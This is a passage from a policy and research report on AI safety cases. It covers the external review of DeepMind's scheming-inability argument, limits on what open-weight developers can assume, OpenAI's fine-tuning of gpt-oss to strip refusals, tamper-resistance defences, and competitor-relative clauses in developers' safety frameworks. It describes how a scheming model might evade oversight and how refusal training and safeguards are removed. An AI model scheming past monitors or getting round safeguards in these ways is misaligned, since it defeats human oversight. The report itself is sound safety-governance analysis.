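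In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe their review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately and noted their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then modelled the system, identified four ways it could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original is inadequate. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

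One counter-case concerns oversight. Google DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a scheming model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth. But it does not specify what this oversight consists of. The safety case covers "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

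The reviewers also doubted that ordinary oversight is as effective as the argument requires. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In each case, ordinary checks failed to stop a single bad change that nobody had tried to hide from reaching a sensitive system. These were accidents, so they don't show how well oversight works against a saboteur, but they contradict the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers add that AI systems can work faster than employees and may produce more than people can realistically check, and that human checkers get tired and come to trust the machine.

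An argument that relies on oversight applies to downstream operators only where that oversight exists, whereas an argument about what a model is unable to do applies wherever someone runs the model. As Barrett and colleagues wrote in August, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Google DeepMind presented its safety case as an inability argument, but part of it depends on Google's own supervision.

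The April review by Barrett and colleagues was strict in judging the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it as research. They praised how clearly the safety case set out its argument and attributed its gaps more to the state of the field than to the company. A research paper can reasonably leave oversight unspecified, but a customer who wanted to rely on the argument still could not check whether its own oversight was comparable.

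### What happened when a customer tried to reuse it

In the August study, Barrett and colleagues tried to use the safety case as a customer would. The fictional robotics company makes machines that work beside people in places such as car factories, and its coding agent would be based on Gemini 2.5. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the safety experts who had to build the argument and the executive who had to decide on it.

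The missing oversight was one of three obstacles. Another was the threshold for harm. Google DeepMind had claimed that the model could not cause "severe harm" but had not defined the term, which the April reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The robotics company could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million. On the reviewers' reading, Google DeepMind's claim would not rule out a $500 million failure, which is fifty times the company's limit. The third obstacle was that the safety case contained unanswered objections, some of them raised by Google DeepMind's own researchers.

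The team first planned to approve Gemini 2.5 for general use throughout the company, but soon restricted the plan to a coding agent for the product developers. Later it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to spend money on developing controls and collecting evidence. The team kept a version of Google DeepMind's inability argument as one supporting branch, but expected to delete it from the next draft.

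The replacement is far from finished. Its main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team divides this allowance as follows:

| Cause of harm | Share of the allowance | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people | 1 in 20,000 | left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | left to a separate safety case |
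| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | outlined, with most evidence still to collect |

Three-quarters of the allowance therefore depends on safety cases outside the project. The team acknowledges that it did not derive the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. The study shows how much work a customer has to do when it cannot reuse the developer's argument, but not whether the customer could do it.

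The August study is also a single trial, with an invented company and a safety case that Google DeepMind had not written for customers. Stephen Barrett led both that study and the April review, and Robin Bloomfield worked on both, so the study does not independently confirm the review. But any customer would have the same difficulty with oversight, because it follows from the structure of Google DeepMind's argument.

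### Should the developer or the operator make the argument?

Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers should supply component safety cases with their models. These would state the conditions of use and describe the known ways the model fails or attackers can subvert it. Developers would also publish capability test results in a form operators can use. The results would be tied to an identified version of the model, so that operators know when an update has made their own safety cases out of date.

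The ideal component safety case would have no conditions. A developer might show that the model cannot cause serious harm under any circumstances, or that it behaves well in all of them. Barrett and colleagues expect the first argument to stop working for the most capable models and know of no example of the second, so for powerful models operators can expect conditional arguments at best.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give reasons to doubt that a component argument can show much. They use "upstream" for model developers' work on general dangers, such as help with making weapons, and "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which examines a system in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important precaution for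 the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach it. Writing a useful list of the robot's hazards therefore requires knowing where it will be used.

Whether a test result is acceptable also depends on what the model is for. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks succeed against some models in tens of per cent of attempts, whereas engineers of safety-critical systems may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Such a jailbreak rate would seem far too high for a safety-critical system, but it could be acceptable if the model only suggests recipes, because a successful jailbreak may then do little damage.

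They also report that safety elements out of context are difficult to analyse even in the car industry. One of them advised on an example, a flat electric motor that can drive a car in several arrangements. The car may have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, one on the rear axle alone, or one for each rear wheel. A fault could have different effects in each arrangement, so the motor's maker has to analyse them all, which is more work than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor does.

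This is a strong argument against a component safety case that tries to cover every use, but a weaker one against a case that states the conditions it covers. The motor's maker could say that it had analysed only the arrangement with a single motor on the rear axle. Buyers who wanted to put a motor in each wheel would then know to do their own analysis. An AI developer could likewise say that it has tested its model on English invoices with human approval, and leave the analysis of other uses to the companies that want them.

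The operator also can't do everything alone, as a medical example from Habli and colleagues shows. Researchers had trained an AI system to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The system recommended large, sudden changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Knowledge of the ward was essential to finding this problem, because testers of a general-purpose model would have had no particular reason to look for it. But to reduce the figure to 8%, the researchers had to change the information the system used and the penalties in its training, then retrain it. A hospital that rents access to someone else's model may be able to find such a hazard, but it usually cannot retrain the model this way.

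Developers also know things about their models that operators cannot discover. Suppose the operator in the payment example replaces its clerks with a second AI model. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar weaknesses, so the second could miss the same forged invoices as the first. The operator may not know what either model was trained on, and unless the developers tell it, it cannot judge whether the second check adds anything.

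Habli and colleagues propose the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which offers a way to divide the work between the developer of a general-purpose model and whoever puts it to use. The argument consists of linked modules. The top module covers whether using the system is ethically acceptable, including who benefits and who bears the risk. Below it is a safety argument about the whole system in its setting, and below that are arguments about the AI models inside the system. The developer would have to show, with high confidence, that the model does not do things that are worrying wherever it is used, such as hiding its behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. Whoever puts the model to use would assess the risk of harm once the setting is known.

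This also lets operators need less from the developer. If an AI component stabilises a drone, engineers can add a monitor that blocks sudden, large changes of direction before they reach the propellers. The model then contributes less to the risk of a collision, so its safety argument may not have to prove as much. The operator in the payment example could similarly cap the size of each payment, which would limit its losses if the clerks missed a forgery.

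The division is sensible, but the modules still have to fit together. Developers describe a model's weaknesses in general terms, for example that it does worse on material unlike its training data, whereas an operator needs to know whether it will misread a Polish invoice. McDermid and colleagues suggest sorting these general weaknesses into classes that engineers could use as prompts when they look for hazards in a particular product. For a self-driving car, one prompt would lead engineers to ask whether road signs differ between France and Germany, and whether the difference could send the car along a dangerous path. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it needs research. Habli and colleagues likewise say that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage, and ask for case studies of real systems.

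### What operators are told, and whether anyone checks

Developers publish documents about their models, usually called model cards or system cards, but these mainly support the developer's own decision to release the model. McDermid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 card rates the risk as low or medium in each category of the company's safety framework, such as cybersecurity and persuasion. An operator can learn from these ratings that OpenAI did not consider the model catastrophically dangerous, but not how often the model would pay a forged invoice.

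The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case on scheming and reports that an experimental version of the model did not reach the company's alert threshold. That safety case is about internal deployment with unspecified oversight, and it does not identify which precautions a customer should copy. According to Barrett and colleagues, frontier developers do not currently provide component safety cases, so an operator generally has no complete list of conditions to meet.

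Contracts can fill only part of this gap. A prohibition, such as OpenAI's rule that approved cybersecurity users may not share their access, limits who uses the model or what they do with it, while an assumption of use concerns what the operator has to build, test or pay for. The operator in the payment example could obey every prohibition and still have clerks who miss 15% of the forgeries. The developer could put the 98% requirement into the contract, but the operator's signature would be no evidence that its clerks meet it.

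Checking is difficult because the developer sees only part of the system. If it hosts the model, it can monitor requests and responses, but it cannot see whether a clerk at another company reads an invoice before approving it. The developer would have to ask for the results of the operator's test with forged invoices, or send someone to repeat the test. A regulator or independent auditor could do this too, but the developer must first state a condition precise enough to test.

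A few careless operators can make a large difference. Suppose that 90% of operators, all with the same number of payments, meet the 98% condition exactly, and the other 10% let every payment through without a check. The average rate of fraudulent payments is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 in 100,000

That is almost six times the rate the developer claimed, and the careless tenth of operators account for about 85% of the fraud. The developer could still discover this from complaints and drop the worst operators. But if a single breach could cause a catastrophe, a developer should rely on an operator's precautions only if it can verify them before giving access. Otherwise, it should assume that the operator takes none.

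The developer can enforce some conditions itself. For example, it could supply the payment function with the model and design it to release money only after someone approves the transfer. Operators could then skip the approval only by connecting the model to their own payment system. But the function could confirm only that someone had clicked "approve", so the operator would still have to find out how many forgeries its clerks miss.

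## What can be assumed once a model's weights are public?

A safety case for an open-weight model can assume very little about how people will use it. Anyone can download, run and alter the model, and its developer can't see how people use their copies. A developer that hosts its model can close the account of an operator who breaks the terms, but the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off access. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old version stays in circulation. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on what the model could do after a capable adversary has altered it.

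### What the developer gives up

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* identifies five safeguards that developers use today: filtering the data a model first learns from, training it further (for example, to refuse harmful requests), monitoring its use, controlling access, and evaluating it before release. Developers can't monitor people who run their own copy of a model or control their access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that users can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model. Only data filtering and pre-release evaluation remain once the weights are public.

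A licence can still forbid harmful uses. It may influence ordinary companies, which have lawyers and can be sued, so a developer might give it some credit for preventing careless use. It deserves almost no credit for stopping someone planning an attack, who can run the model on a private computer where nobody will notice the breach.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms. These companies can monitor requests, and governments can regulate the companies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has lost control of a model. But a determined attacker can look for the host with the weakest checks or avoid hosts entirely, since some open-weight models run on a personal device.

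Developers can also lose some control over models whose weights they haven't published. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told British MPs that the company could halt a dangerous model if it controlled it, but that it doesn't always have control when another company provides the model. OpenAI still knows which company to call, whereas nobody has a complete list of the people who hold copies of a public model.

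### Testing the model an attacker would make

Because outsiders can change the model, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to assess a range of possible variants and treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. Ordinary tests of the released version give only a lower bound on what the worst variant can do.

An open-weight model can score much lower on a test of dangerous capabilities as released than after someone modifies it. Human experts score roughly 20% on OpenAI's test of long written answers about biological threats. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

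*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI assessed the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible, because anyone who could do that would gain little from downloading one.

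The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that. The team first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's general ability. It then tried to make the model as capable as possible in each field.

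For comparison, OpenAI tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | one point better on one test, worse on three | clearly ahead on one test, level or slightly ahead on the others |
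| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | about the same on average | about 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | worse | not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | both 0% without hints | not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that it was, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

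This is an inability argument, and it doesn't depend on users following the licence. But it assumes attackers won't do much better than OpenAI's researchers did. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they might. The team used a fairly small set of training data and simple tools, and it did not try training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The SecureBio results also leave little margin, since the altered model was already about as good as o3.

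The study's other conclusion, that gpt-oss adds little to what existing open-weight models can do, has an error in the opposite direction. The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

Extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses can make that many attempts in private, but someone breaking into a live system would risk discovery, so the model could be much more useful for the first kind of attack than the second.

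### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's study remains unusual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models are rarely analysed under malicious fine-tuning, and that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ widely between developers, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model.

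Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. It also cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. This makes the 2025 results a poor guide to the latest releases. Reviewers of these models need to know how an altered version performed, and a high refusal rate is not a substitute.

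### A safety case with no end date

When the deployment window of a hosted model ends, its developer can reassess the risk and withdraw the model if it has become too dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can also write a new safety case, but can't withdraw the model.

The length of the window can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model has a steady 0.05% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. With a one-year window, it meets the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. If the window is three years, the total risk is about 0.15% and the model fails.

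The yearly chance may not stay steady either, because attacks get cheaper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that making a model dangerous costs $4 million today and that the cost halves every year. After seven years it is about $31,000, roughly the budget of the novice in the safety case for safeguards against misuse. A developer that considered only well-funded adversaries at release would by then have missed most of the people who could afford the attack.

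New tools can also improve an old model without retraining. Most of the gains in biology that Wallace and colleagues saw came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so a better browsing tool might raise the model's score again. In cybersecurity, the model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and better scaffolding could correct some of these problems.

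A safety case for a nuclear waste site can rely on guards for 100 years, but the developer of an open-weight model can no longer control access to it from the day of release. Nuclear regulators also assume that anyone who drills into a site in the future will use present-day methods, and a similar assumption is harder to defend for AI.

A developer who argues that nobody will bother with its model in a few years, because better ones will exist, needs separate evidence for that claim, since it is a forecast about what other developers will release. The forecast may well be right, and that would limit how much the old model adds to the danger.

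### Can weights resist tampering?

If refusal training is easy to remove, a developer might try to build a model that is hard to retrain for harm. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines what such a defence must achieve. The attacker has the weights, controls all further training, including how long it lasts, and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable. A defence can therefore either prevent the model from learning the harmful answers or ensure that it loses its general ability if someone tries to teach them.

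Researchers measure both with a "loss", which is lower the better a model predicts a given kind of text. Let L_h be the loss on harmful answers and L_c the loss on ordinary tasks, and suppose a tester chooses limits h and c below which the model counts as good at each. The defence holds for N training updates if, after every update up to the Nth,

L_h > h or L_c > c

An attacker can keep fine-tuning a model beyond the N updates covered by a test. The paper finds that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, so a test of 1,000 updates is not evidence of how well a defence would hold after 100,000.

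Fine-tuning is also only one method of attack. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists others, such as editing or removing parameters and merging the model with another, and reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of attacks.

Some proposals do better by assuming a weaker attacker. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), the developer leaves most of the model open to ordinary fine-tuning but protects a small part that matters for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The analysis excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, because those attacks cost far more than ordinary fine-tuning. The adversary in OpenAI's study, who has at least $1 million to spend, could still be able to afford them. Before using the defence in a safety case, a developer would have to show what the excluded attacks cost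 and who could pay for them.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has better support than adding defences after the initial training. A model that has never seen the material has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to supply that knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 result in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning related capabilities through fine-tuning than later defences did.

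OpenAI had a less encouraging result. It roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. The two findings are compatible, since half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from, and gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differ in other ways. But a developer can't claim much credit for filtering alone. It has to test what the model still knows and how quickly an attacker can teach it the rest. The test should include web browsing, because the filtered documents are still on the internet.

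### Arguments for and against open release

Supporters of open release emphasise access and price. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. It proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaching antitrust law if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations. It concedes that these models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and that the range of capability meeting both conditions may be narrow.

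Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internals without the developer's permission. They help defenders too. A small software company can use the model to search its own code for weaknesses without applying to a vetted access programme or sending the code to anyone else.

Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority and warns that it will otherwise leave the field to China. A safer American model would help the many users who never tamper with their copy. It would do less against attackers, who could remove its refusals or download a different model.

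Opponents can point out that publication gives the same capabilities to everyone who wants to do harm. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* notes that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. This evidence is somewhat reassuring but biased, because companies that host closed models can see and report misuse, while nobody can do so for copies on private computers. Attackers can also use an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so publication can weaken another developer's safety case.

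The arguments for openness are most convincing when even the altered model is far below the dangerous level. When it is closer to that level, a mistake matters more than it would for a hosted model, because the developer cannot undo it. This gives the developer a reason to wait. It could host the model for several months, let outside experts try to make dangerous versions under supervision, and publish the weights only if the experts fail. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes a tiered approach that bases the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment.

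### The British committee's proposals

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers open-weight models easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and calls for stronger ones.

A House of Commons select committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and to appoint a regulator, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. For open-weight models, the powers that apply before release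 matter most, because a regulator can order a company to suspend a hosted service but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

The committee also recommends a new assessment whenever a high-risk system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. This would be hard to apply to a model with public weights, because a stranger might make such a change by fine-tuning it, and the developer might never hear of it. Assessing altered versions of the model before release would cover at least some of these changes.

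Britain cannot solve the problem alone, because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, both open and closed. The committee acknowledges that these firms are beyond British jurisdiction. It therefore asks ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, including cooperation on high-risk releases. It also asks them not to delay safeguards at home while they negotiate.

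## May a developer relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker?

A safeguard prevents less harm if misusers can switch to another company's model when they are refused. Several developers therefore take rivals' models into account in their safety frameworks, and some reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. This reasoning can be sound for some kinds of misuse, but it requires facts about the rival that a developer can rarely establish. It fails for harms that grow with the number of users or that involve more than one model.

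### Choosing a baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses with its safeguards in place, and marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model.

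The choice can decide whether a model passes. In this invented example, the figures are the yearly chance of some catastrophe:

| AI models available in the world | Chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00% |
| Only the developer's new model | 1.70% |
| Only rivals' models | 1.80% |
| Both | 1.85% |

The new model adds 0.7 percentage points against a pre-AI baseline but 0.05 points against a post-AI baseline, which includes the rivals' models, because most of the people who would misuse it would otherwise have misused a rival's. A developer with a limit of 0.1 points would therefore fail on the first comparison and pass on the second with the same model.

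The post-AI baseline better measures the effect of a single decision, provided that rivals would act the same way whatever the developer did. The pre-AI baseline measures the total danger AI has added, which can't be seen by examining one company's decision. A baseline can also be fixed at a particular date. In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline doesn't change if other companies release dangerous models later.

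Comparing risks is attractive because absolute risk is hard to estimate when catastrophes are rare. Other industries do it too; for example, the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named for its French initials, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A developer that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival is comparing itself with bad practice rather than with the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

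### What the companies' frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. These clauses differ in what they allow and how much the developer must prove.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit conditions. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. But it must:

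- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's
- share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version of its safety framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

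The clause may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, the company designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and responded with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still lets it lower the recommended security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

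Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

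Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. However, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this an "escape clause" and point out that it made all the commitments conditional in principle.

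Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the earlier version, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new version, it starts from weaker requirements for future models and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using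 the model or stealing its weights. Under its own plan, the company promises to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results, but it does not promise that this work will make the model safe enough.

Some of this work has clear targets that a developer can meet whatever its rivals do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, meeting a goal it had set for January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the target was to match or exceed everything that participants in its public bounty programme could find.

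Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it judges that industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must describe what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how this affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

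Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the directors, must approve it too. This requirement makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually. But the board and the trust depend largely on Anthropic's account of its competitors and, like the chief executive, cannot see other companies' secrets.

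Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
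- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

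The first two commitments don't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Neither applies because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not committed to pausing in them.

OpenAI needs proof about a rival before it may relax its safeguards, so they stay in place if it knows too little. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if it has proof about its rivals, so the same uncertainty leaves it free to continue. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

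This question became more immediate on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. A model that Anthropic will "imminently develop" is enough for the first scenario, but the commitment to delay still applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

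### When rivals need not count as thieves

The policy also assumes restraint from other developers, but only if they are bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic recommends that developers of models that can automate research protect the weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by such a regime. Developers who are bound by one need not be "treated as threats to each other's model weights".

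The condition makes more sense as a claim about the consequences of theft than as a guarantee against it, because a company that obeys safety rules might still steal a competitor's model. If the thief has to apply the same safeguards, the stolen model may be less dangerous than it would be with someone free to remove them. The regime would need to cover stolen models and inspect companies closely enough to find them.

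The assumption may not let a developer relax its safeguards much. If a foreign intelligence service outside the regime is a stronger attacker than any rival company, the developer must defend against the intelligence service anyway. The regime also does not exist yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for laws to regulate frontier AI in November 2026. If a company later left such a regime, the others would need time to strengthen their security, so a safety case that used the assumption should also explain how the developer would notice the departure and what it would do in the meantime.

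### What a developer can know about its rivals

Williams and colleagues break the argument for relaxing safeguards into three steps. The developer has to show that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. The companies' frameworks do not explain how to carry out any of these steps.

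A developer may struggle to judge even its own model's capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on public test results, which may be based on different methods or exaggerate what the model can do. Overestimating a rival's capabilities would make the developer's own safeguards seem less useful than they are.

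A proper risk assessment needs extensive access to the developer. In late 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, with access to interviews, private data and an unredacted risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A competitor would have to make the same judgement without any of this access.

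The models that had accelerated Anthropic's research most were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so a competitor testing only the company's public models would have missed them. Anthropic also removed details from METR's published findings. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. This is a good safety reason for secrecy, but it also prevents competitors from checking whether they may relax their own safeguards.

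Internal models matter less for misuse by the public, because ordinary users can't access them. A developer can buy access to a rival's public model, test it on the same dangerous tasks as its own model and compare the results. Joint evaluations, which companies have occasionally run, could provide better evidence. But for theft of weights or loss of control over a model, the most capable internal model may matter most.

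Public testing also reveals something about a model's safeguards, as FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreak costs did, but it doesn't reveal all of them. For example, a developer can't see how often a rival reports users to the police or how well it guards its weights. The developer may also conclude that a rival lacks a safeguard when the rival has achieved the same result another way, such as by filtering the training data.

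Errors become more likely when a developer has several rivals, because one careless competitor may be enough to justify relaxing. Say that a developer assesses five rivals, all of which are in fact as careful as it is, and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one to be dangerous and poorly protected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A developer that assesses a rival's safeguards also has an interest in finding them weak, because it could then save money and computing power by relaxing its own. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, so the savings could be large. An independent assessor would be more credible, especially one that could look inside both companies.

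### Would total risk stay the same?

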